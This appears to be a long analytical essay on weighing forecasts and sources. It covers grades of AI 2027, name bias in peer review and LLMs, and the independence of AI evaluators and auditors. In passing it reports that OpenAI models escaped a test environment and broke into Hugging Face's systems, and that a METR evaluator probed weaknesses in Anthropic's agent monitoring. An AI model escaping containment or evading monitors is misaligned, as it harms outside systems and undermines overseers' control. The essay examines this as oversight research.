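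These incentives matter less when a reader uses the median of many forecasts. Romer and Romer thought they were unlikely to explain the commercial forecasters' errors. In simple models, the distortions leave the median close to what forecasters truly expect, and Romer and Romer cited a study in which the data contradicted the models' predictions. A reader who follows a single famous forecaster is at greater risk, because the forecaster may have become famous for an exaggerated forecast that happened to come true.

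### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommended the scenario partly because of its authors' forecasting records. Kokotajlo had written a post in 2021 that, according to the blog, could pass for a slightly garbled history of the following years, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the think tank RAND.

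The ranking is probably better evidence than a single post, because it compares Lifland with other people. The claims in a post tend to be right or wrong together, and readers mostly hear about posts that turned out well. If 100 people had each written a post with a 5% chance of looking prophetic by luck, about five would now have impressive reputations.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo marked their own predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Some of the individual results were:

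| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The headline figure depends on choices that Lifland and Kokotajlo made after seeing the results. They averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally would have raised the average to 75% and the median to 84%, so their choice is some reassurance that they weren't inflating their grade.

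Other choices in grading a forecast are harder to settle. METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as a central projection from AI Futures Project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph the group had shown readers, which contained an error. A forecaster's record should normally rest on what readers saw, so the figure to use here is 0.66. The group also had to grade how much AI was speeding up AI research, although nobody had measured this well. It explained that its starting estimate for early 2025 had been too high. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the low grade was due more to this revised estimate than to slow progress.

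Measuring pace also makes it hard for the scenario to fail. The prediction of 85% on SWE-bench Verified was wrong, but on this scale it counts as slower progress than expected. Because the authors predicted single figures rather than probabilities, readers can't calculate a Brier score or tell how much a miss should surprise the authors. However, the group publishes its predictions and grades in a spreadsheet, so a sceptic can regrade them.

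Having an outsider grade a forecast doesn't produce a verdict any sooner. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded eight predictions from a 2024 essay that expected human-level AI by 2027. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to change the criteria later.

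### Experts and superforecasters on AI

Surveys are easier to score because many people answer the same precise questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a 2025 survey by the website AI Digest. According to AI Futures Project, the respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81%. They also expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. No single correction would have fixed both forecasts, because the group overestimated the benchmark score and underestimated revenue.

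In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier questions). The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the forecasts had Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

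The outcome favours the experts' forecast by 8.6/2.3, or 3.7 to 1. One question can't show which group is better in general, but forecasters with a superb record elsewhere still made a very large mistake about AI.

### Scenarios without a score

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is the first edition of the UK Government Office for Science's scenarios, which the Office developed quickly for an international summit in November 2023. It scored each of the five futures from 1 to 5 on five uncertainties:

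| Uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The scenarios' capability scores cover every level except 2, so almost any rate of progress would resemble one of them. As with the 2026 edition, a mixture of scenarios wouldn't count as a mistake either. The scenarios could most clearly fall short on global cooperation, where none scores above 3. If governments cooperate closely on AI by 2030, no scenario will have prepared planners for it.

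In 2023 the Office deliberately left out largely favourable futures, but the rewritten stories in *AI Scenarios 2030* include one with a booming economy. That change might reflect new evidence, a mistake in the first edition or a different view of what planners need. If the Office had given AI Disappoints a 30% chance in 2023 and 5% in 2026, readers could see how far its expectations had moved and score both forecasts in 2030.

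Words such as "likely" are too vague to score precisely. In the first edition, GO-Science said that a few large companies were "likely to dominate" the most advanced AI over the next few years. If that proves correct, its Brier score would be 0.16 if "likely" meant 60%, and 0.01 if it meant 90%. If it proves wrong, the Office could say that it had never ruled out the alternative. Departments may find the scenarios useful, but the Office can't build a forecasting record from them, so readers will have to decide whether to trust the next set based on its evidence and reasoning.

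## When does a publisher's name mislead its readers?

Even a report with no errors can mislead people if they give the name on it the wrong weight. Academic journals and conferences can measure how much a name affects judgment by showing the same manuscript to some reviewers with the author's name and to others without it. These experiments concern authors rather than publishers, but the reviewers, much like readers of a report from a famous institute, must decide how far the name should affect their trust in the work.

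### Famous names in peer review

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe an experiment at a computer science conference. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and let only one group see who had written each paper. They assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group.

They looked for favouritism by comparing papers that the blind reviewers had rated equally. Among the reviewers who saw names, the odds of a favourable review were 1.63 times as high if a paper had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university, and 2.10 times as high if it came from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If an ordinary paper had a 30% chance of a favourable review, a paper from one of those companies with the same blind ratings would have a 47% chance. Reviewers who saw names and those who didn't gave similar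 scores on average, so names seem to have affected which papers reviewers favoured without changing how generous they were overall.

Tomkins and Heavlin worked at Google, whose papers benefited when reviewers saw the names. They still recommended that the conference seriously consider hiding the names, which went somewhat against their employer's interest.

The results may exaggerate the favouritism, though. Two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38), so even their average is a rough measure of quality, with a reliability of about 55% by a standard formula. If famous authors do write better papers, nearly half of that difference would remain after adjusting for the blind ratings, so a reviewer who noticed the better quality and ignored the name would still look biased. Reviewers could also say which papers they wanted to review, and those who saw names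 tended to prefer papers from top institutions.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided the problem of measuring quality by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript named only Smith, only Inoua or nobody. The 313 reviewers in these three groups made the following recommendations:

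| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Smith's name also made people more likely to agree to review. In two further groups, 38.5% of those who replied agreed when the invitation named Smith as the author, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua.

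### Bias or reasonable use of information?

Reviewers may be unable to tell whether the authors handled the data carefully or tried several analyses before reporting one, and an author's record is some evidence about that. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge that seeing authors' names might help reviewers make better judgements overall.

That defence doesn't apply to every result of the Nobel experiment. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings to the paper's organisation and to its figures and tables. They could judge these directly from the paper, so the author's name should have made no difference. Huber and colleagues compare the result to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises people's ratings of others.

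The penalty for Inoua is also hard to justify. A reviewer who doesn't know who wrote a paper should already allow for the fact that most authors aren't Nobel laureates, so learning that the author is little known should hardly matter. Suppose, as a simplification, that every author is either like Smith or like Inoua, and that rejection rates behave like probabilities. If w is the share of authors like Smith, the rejection rate for the anonymous paper should be

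48% = w × 23% + (1 − w) × 65%

which gives a w of about 40%. Reviewers would have had to believe that four in ten anonymous papers came from someone of Smith's standing. Most real authors fall somewhere between the two, which makes the figure less absurd, but it does suggest that reviewers marked Inoua down too far. The experiment used only one paper and one laureate, so the effect could be smaller for less famous people.

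An older study of whether authors' names and affiliations sway reviewers is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Tomkins and colleagues recount how the psychologists Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the same journals under invented names and obscure affiliations. Editors and reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods. But Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the original names, and peer review is so inconsistent that some of the eight would probably have been rejected under those names too. When a machine-learning conference had two committees review some of the same papers separately, the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38% to 64% of the papers the first had chosen.

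Even if reviewers give an author's name the right weight, readers can count it again. Someone who trusts a paper because it passed peer review, and then trusts it more because a laureate wrote it, may be counting the laureate's fame twice, since the reviewers may have already considered it. Readers make a similar mistake when they treat two reports with a shared origin as independent.

### Logos on news headlines

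Social media companies have tried to help users spot false stories by making publishers more visible. *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (Dias, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) tested this on 562 Americans. Everyone saw the same 24 headlines, half of them true, laid out like Facebook posts. One group saw no publisher, another saw the web address in small grey text, and a third also saw a banner with the publisher's logo. The groups were about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones. In a second experiment with 1,845 people, the banner again made no difference.

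The likely reason is that people could already guess a good deal from the headlines. Other volunteers' ratings of how much they trusted each publisher correlated at 0.73 with how accurate its headlines had seemed without any label.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a fake-news site's headlines are true and 90% of a newspaper's are. A reader who sees a wild headline and is already 95% sure it comes from the fake-news site should give it a 23.5% chance of being true. Seeing the site's logo lowers that only to 20%. If she had seen a sober headline and been 90% sure it came from the newspaper, she would give it an 83% chance, and the fake-news logo would seem to lower that to 20% too.

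In an experiment with 2,007 people, Dias and colleagues found that naming a headline's publisher affected belief when trust in the publisher didn't match the headline's plausibility. It lowered belief in plausible headlines from distrusted sites and raised belief in implausible ones from trusted sites.

But the drop from 83% to 20% would be a mistake if the site's more plausible headlines are true more often than the rest. Dias and colleagues checked 120 plausible headlines from distrusted sites. They found 65 entirely true and 34 at least partly false, and couldn't settle the other 21. So about two-thirds of the headlines they could settle were entirely true.

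They concluded that emphasising publishers could backfire, because it would lower belief in more true headlines than false ones. That goes a little too far, because a third is a high rate of falsehood, and a reader who was 83% confident would be right to drop to about 66%. Whether the label does harm depends on how far belief falls, and ratings on a four-point scale can't really measure that. A headline's plausibility is also an imperfect guide to trust in its publisher. In a broader set of 600 headlines, the correlation between the two was only 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another, so a label could still give readers new information.

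### Language models and their sources

Many people now use AI systems to find or summarise reports, so how these systems respond to a publisher's name can affect what people read. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four language models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contentious topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, including no stated author, "a person", and "a person from China". With no author given, agreement averaged over 90%.

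All four models agreed less with statements when told that the writer was Chinese. The drop was largest in DeepSeek's model, at 6 points overall and 24 on international politics. It agreed 85% with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence when told that the author was "a person", and 0% when told that the author was Chinese. Grok 2, from the American company xAI, went from 95% to 0% agreement with a statement in favour of public healthcare when told that the author was American.

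Germani and Spitale think the models associate people with their government's position and rate a statement lower when it doesn't match. If so, the models were using nationality to judge whether a statement suited its author, not whether it was right. A reader should treat an adverse report in nearly the opposite way, because a person who contradicts their own government may be taking a risk, which if anything suggests sincerity. Since most of the statements were opinions, the experiment shows that the models were inconsistent, not that they made more factual errors.

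Newer models also have favourite sources. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave twelve AI agents 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of search results that met the same requirements, except that one also met an extra requirement. When an agent chose only one of the pair, it typically chose the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a source it favoured and the better one came from a source it avoided. The rate was 19% when both sources were neutral, and 2% when the better result came from the favoured source and the worse one from the avoided source.

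Some of this preference could be sensible, since a booking site may be more reliable in ways that a short search result doesn't mention. But when Song and colleagues attached different source names to the same content, every agent chose it more often under a favoured name. The preference weakened when the researchers supplied information missing from the results, which suggests that the agents were partly using the name to fill gaps. People do this too, and it is reasonable as long as the information is missing.

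In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models identical content under different source names, and telling the models to ignore the names was largely ineffective. The models also tended to treat similar-looking names as the same source, so the paper warns about impersonation. Conversely, one small model preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its X handle.

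AI reviewers of academic papers also seem to react to prestige. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that showing a language model the authors' identities cut how often it recommended rejection by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter. In every field, the model also rated the quality of papers from less prestigious institutions lower.

### A good name in the wrong field

A reputation earned in one field may be worth little in another. Khan and colleagues found that models often allowed for this. When choosing reading for a seminar, the models picked papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was health and 19% if it was computer vision. They did less well on computational linguistics, where they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation.

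Honesty probably carries over between fields better than competence does. A government that is careful with its business surveys has no obvious reason to be dishonest about dangerous AI models, but counting firms that use AI takes different skills from judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. In its AI scenarios, the British government reported a figure from its own survey, but it also mistook a company's precaution for a finding. A reader who trusted the second claim because officials are good at surveys would have been misled.

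### Ratings inherited from a venue

Some websites turn a publisher's reputation into a score. One AI reference site gives a US government evaluation 5 out of 5 for credibility, with a note that the rating is "inherited from publication venue". The same body's next evaluation would presumably also get a 5, even if its tests were poor.

If 90% of a publisher's evaluations are sound, someone who knows only the publisher's name can sensibly start with 90% confidence in any one of them. But a rating based only on the publisher's name stays the same when a particular evaluation turns out to be badly done. Such a rating would have given the climate-damage paper in *Nature* the highest score until at least the day the journal retracted it.

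A single rating can also cover claims of very different quality. The US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models came with measurements that another team could repeat and with the Commerce Secretary's political judgement about foreign AI. A reader might take a single rating of 5 to cover both.

The site discloses where its rating came from, but a reader who misses the note will probably assume that someone assessed the document. If that reader already trusts the government, they might treat the 5 as a second reason to believe the evaluation, when it only repeats the first.

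### Sound findings from disliked sources

Readers can also reject good evidence because they dislike its publisher. Someone who distrusts Chinese companies might ignore DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score for V4, even though the US government reran the test and got almost the same result. A reader who distrusts the US government could make the same mistake by dismissing its finding that V4 did worse on held-out tests, even though outside data support that finding.

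Caution about DeepSeek's score was reasonable before the rerun, just as it is reasonable for doctors to trust industry-funded trials somewhat less. But it is a mistake to remain as cautious after someone with the opposite stake has confirmed the score.

### When to hide the name

Hiding the name works best when judges can see nearly everything that matters, as when they check a short proof or decide whether a table is clear. It can also help outsiders. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see authors' names. The conferences may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

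Hiding a publisher's name does the most harm when the publisher has a stake in the finding and could have left something out. In the earlier invented example, a reader who began at even odds should be 62% confident in a "safe" verdict from the developer and 82% confident in one from the independent tester. If she can't tell which of them issued the verdict, and thinks each equally likely, she should be 70% confident, which is too much trust in the developer and too little in the tester. The American Economic Association stopped hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2011, partly because reviewers couldn't assess authors' conflicts of interest.

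The association also found anonymity hard to maintain. Many papers appear online before review, and Tomkins and colleagues cite software that could identify 40–50% of authors from anonymous papers, and 80% of those who had published at least 100 papers. Anonymity also doesn't always help a novice much. Huber and colleagues found that reviewers who knew Inoua had written the paper when they agreed to review it were more lenient than those who learned his name only later. He did slightly better under full anonymity than when his name was shown from the start, but the difference was not statistically significant.

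Readers can reduce the influence of a publisher's name by judging the document before looking at who published it. The name can then help with what the document doesn't show, such as whether the publisher had a reason to leave out other results. Withholding the source can also expose a language model's bias. A press release on idw, a German science news service, about Germani and Spitale's study recommends asking the model the same question with and without the source, and having it score evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments separately.

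The conference experiment offers a little evidence that reviewers keep their early judgements after learning who wrote a paper. Once everyone had submitted their scores, the organisers showed the authors' names to the blind reviewers too. In the discussion that followed, those reviewers changed 41 scores and the others changed 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

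## Which arrangements make a publisher's word worth more?

A "safe" verdict is stronger evidence when its publisher passes fewer unsafe products. The best evidence on how to achieve this comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors who measured factory pollution.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm. Each factory originally hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator could close factories that broke the limits. Many people would have called the auditors independent, because they were separate companies and the regulator could revoke their licences if they lied.

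Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years. They put about half the factories, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Factories under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average.
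- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some factories that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The usual fee was also less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so auditors were probably making up some of the numbers.

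The results for all pollutants together were:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Excess reported by the auditors | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

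These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for an auditor's report that a reading was within the limit, if we assume that the colleges were always right and that auditors never failed a reading that should have passed. Under the old rules, auditors passed 65% of bad readings (28.8 of every 44.3), which gives a ratio of 1/0.65, or about 1.5. Under the new rules, they passed 14% (5.4 of every 38.5), which gives a ratio of about 7. A reader who started at even odds should have been 61% confident in a clean report under the old rules and 88% confident under the new ones. The old auditors were about as lenient as the hypothetical developer that passed 60% of its own unsafe products.

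Factories responded by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the average fall also depends on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of all readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

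Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The higher fee alone probably didn't make auditors honest, because doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more per audit and the average fee rose by only 21,000. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

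### Choosing and paying the evaluator

AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluation usually happens because a developer has agreed to it or commissioned it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says third-party assessments may help confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts", which seems to let developers decide which contexts are appropriate.

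An evaluator that depends on a developer's fee has a reason to please the developer. Letting the developer choose its evaluator can do damage even if somebody else pays, because evaluators that want more work benefit from a reputation for leniency. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that couldn't get a top rating for a bundle of risky mortgages from one agency could go to another, and investors relied on the rating it ended up with.

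Changing only one of these conditions may therefore achieve little. Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover honest work, and that checks would be a weak deterrent if factories could still choose lenient auditors. Kalkar and colleagues want AI companies to pay into a compulsory fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. They compare this to the fees drug companies pay towards US government reviews of their products.

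A fund wouldn't remove every source of bias. The pool of qualified AI evaluators is small, and Kalkar and colleagues cite research on how much they share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk with developers' staff. An evaluator might miss a problem because everyone she knows considers it unimportant. Waiting periods for people moving between evaluator and developer jobs could help a little, and hiring evaluators from other fields would probably help more.

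### Access, time and the right to publish

An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model can't tell whether the company's staff respond when their monitoring software raises an alarm. With so little access, an evaluator can report no problems after checking much less than readers may assume. Too little time has a similar effect, because the evaluator runs the planned tests but can't investigate odd results.

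Both problems affected an investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

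If a developer can block publication, even a thorough evaluation may mislead the public, because the developer could commission several and release only the most favorable, like the drug company that ran four trials and published one. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their plan before testing, label anything they try later as exploratory, and list in their reports what they couldn't assess because information was missing. CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance, much like the first of these proposals.

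For AI, the equivalent of the colleges' visits in Gujarat is repeat testing by another team. This is easiest with a benchmark score, especially on held-out tests. It is much harder with a judgement that a company's internal controls are adequate, because there is no agreed threshold for adequacy and no instrument to measure it again. Kalkar and colleagues propose reserving money for replication that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block, but acknowledge that the field still lacks reliable methods for many of the questions evaluators will face.

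The number of organisations named on a report can also exaggerate how much checking took place, because some of them may not have measured anything themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. In each test, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing for one of the tests and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model.

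Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access it needed had partial independence at most. The sample is small, and the authors scored the projects using their own framework, but the finding fits a common worry that whoever supplies these resources can withdraw them.

### Audit cards and assurance levels

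The easiest proposal to implement is to require evaluators to disclose the conditions they worked under. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that every evaluation report should say who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work.

One paper scored 20 reports on advanced AI models, some from developers and some from outsiders, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for full disclosure. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how evaluators were chosen and paid. Seventeen of the 20, including METR's, gave no information on integrity. Since most reports leave this out, a reader can infer almost nothing from its absence. If cards disclosing these details became standard, a blank space under "who paid"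 would be much more suspicious.

A completed card lets a reader spot a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Gujarat's old auditors could have truthfully disclosed that the factory had hired and paid them, and their readings would have been no better. Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly reports disclosed these things, so a high score doesn't mean that an evaluation was sound. They accept that some details may be confidential and suggest redacting them.

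*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels showing how much an auditor had to take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Higher levels require wider access to the company, including its internal use of AI and its process for making safety decisions. At the top level, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

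Doubt about a company's honesty limits how far its good news can persuade a reader, and only the top level would remove that limit. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. They describe level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. So even a favourable audit currently leaves open the possibility that the company deceived the auditor. Stating the level, rather than just saying "audited", would at least warn readers of this.

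The paper's title page lists authors from more than 20 organisations, but according to a note, except for the lead author, being listed doesn't imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer. Some of the authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate AI models and could gain work if audits became common. That is a reason to check their case for more auditing, though admitting that half of their scale is out of reach doesn't obviously help them sell audits.

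### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's and usually work in the developer's offices. METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has committed to an ongoing arrangement.

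A clean report is stronger evidence when the evaluator has attacked the real monitoring system than when they have only read a description of it. But the report covers only what the evaluator examined. Charnock and colleagues stress that both early assessments were short, used few people and looked at a narrow range of activity. They recommend continuous assessment instead, covering how companies monitor their agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether the models pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

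They also recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the evaluator would say whether anything removed affected the conclusions. Without that statement, readers can't tell a harmless redaction from one that hides the main result.

Kalkar and colleagues are more sceptical. They report that disputes over publication have already arisen, and they fear evaluation on developers' terms will come to seem normal. They also think embedded evaluators will concentrate on the catastrophic risks that developers talk about and neglect everyday harm in workplaces and public services. They work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from the broader market they propose, but a hospital clearly can't learn from a test of a company's internal agents whether a product works on its patients.

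### Verification organisations and the new laws

An independent verification organisation would be a licensed body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. In the version Kalkar and colleagues favour, a separate authority would license these organisations and inspect a sample of their work, and the compulsory fund would pay them. This is the closest of the proposals to the Gujarat reform. A favourable verdict would show that a vetted evaluator, with no need to please the company, had found that one version of a system met the requirements for one use. It wouldn't apply to the next version or to the company in general.

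The company and the licensing body would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had something to correct. Bodies that settle disputes and businesses that use the system would get the parts relevant to them, while policymakers and standards bodies would get anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. The public would get a short statement of each evaluation's result, conditions and limitations. Kalkar and colleagues admit that much of what the scheme needs doesn't exist yet, including accredited training for evaluators and agreed standards for their methods.

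Three recent US state laws contain parts of this idea. Kalkar and colleagues summarise them as follows:

| Law | What it does | What it requires of developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | Lets a state agency designate verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, with designation due by 2028 | Nothing: using one is voluntary |
| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | Makes AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | No duty to commission an audit |
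| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers | A yearly outside audit for large developers of the most advanced AI, from 2028 |

California's designation will be some evidence that an evaluator is competent. But a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to request an evaluation, so the published verdicts will probably make the industry look better than it is. Registration under AB 1405 is weaker evidence, since being listed doesn't show that an auditor does good work.

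Developers covered by the Illinois law can't avoid an audit, which removes that kind of selection. Kalkar and colleagues say the audits are about catastrophic risk, but the text that Charnock and colleagues quote is narrower. Developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with that section of the law, which also requires them to publish their own safety framework. A company with a vague framework could presumably pass the audit, as long as it met that section's requirements. The word "retain" suggests that the developer will hire the auditor itself. Financial independence should rule out an auditor that owns shares in the company, but perhaps not one that hopes to be hired again next year.

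California will vet evaluators but won't require developers to use them, while Illinois will require developers to use auditors, whom they apparently choose themselves. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require both vetting and use, with assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

### Knowing more or speaking freely

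Developers know the most about their own systems, while complete outsiders have the least to lose by criticising them. An embedded evaluator is in between, because she learns a great deal but may lose her access if she publishes something damaging. Adan and colleagues cite the argument that researchers who depend on companies' equipment feel this pressure even when nobody censors them.

A hypothetical example can show how many flaws an embedded evaluator would have to bury to cancel the benefit of its better access. Suppose an outsider finds 40% of serious flaws and an embedded evaluator finds 80%, and both give a clean report to 95% of sound systems. The outsider publishes every flaw it finds, but the embedded evaluator may bury some and issue a clean report instead.

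| Evaluator | Flawed systems given a clean report | Likelihood ratio of a clean report | Confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
| Embedded, buries nothing | 20% | 4.8 | 83% |
| Embedded, buries a quarter of flaws found | 40% | 2.4 | 70% |
| Embedded, buries half of flaws found | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |

With these rates, the embedded evaluator's clean report is better evidence than the outsider's as long as she withholds less than half of what she finds. If she publishes a serious flaw, her report deserves extra weight because she risked her access by publishing it.

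On a LessWrong post by Buck of Redwood Research about third-party risk assessment, a commenter compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about fraud at Enron because it couldn't afford to lose the client. Buck agreed that the tension was concerning, but replied that Redwood was mostly not in that position because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers. Losing them would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence. Readers can judge other evaluators the same way, by asking how much of their income and work would disappear if one developer stopped cooperating.

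The Gujarat experiment supports a more hopeful answer. The same audit firms that issued false reports under one set of rules were much more truthful under another, so evaluators who soften their findings today might stop if they worked on better terms. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator with binding powers settle disputes over access, so that a developer couldn't punish an evaluator by denying her access. But the Gujarat auditors reported numbers that a college could check, and it would be harder to catch an embedded evaluator who describes a serious problem as "an area for improvement."

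Softening is also hard to catch when the evidence is secret. Buck distinguishes reports that include the facts behind their conclusions from those that amount to "based on private facts, things look ok". Readers of either kind have to trust the evaluator not to lie about the facts, but readers of the second kind must also trust her judgement. He puts CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in the first group and METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in the second. Secrecy can be worth accepting if a company would otherwise show its evidence to nobody, but a reader should then give the evaluator's independence more weight.

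Evaluators also have to decide what to say about a company that refuses access. If they make their best guess, a company with unusually bad practices gains by keeping quiet. If they assume the worst, people who know the company may stop believing them. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, which scored developers on safety and initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind said this made the scores less credible. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators return a formal finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. Companies would try to avoid that finding only if customers, insurers or regulators treated it as a reason not to trust the product.
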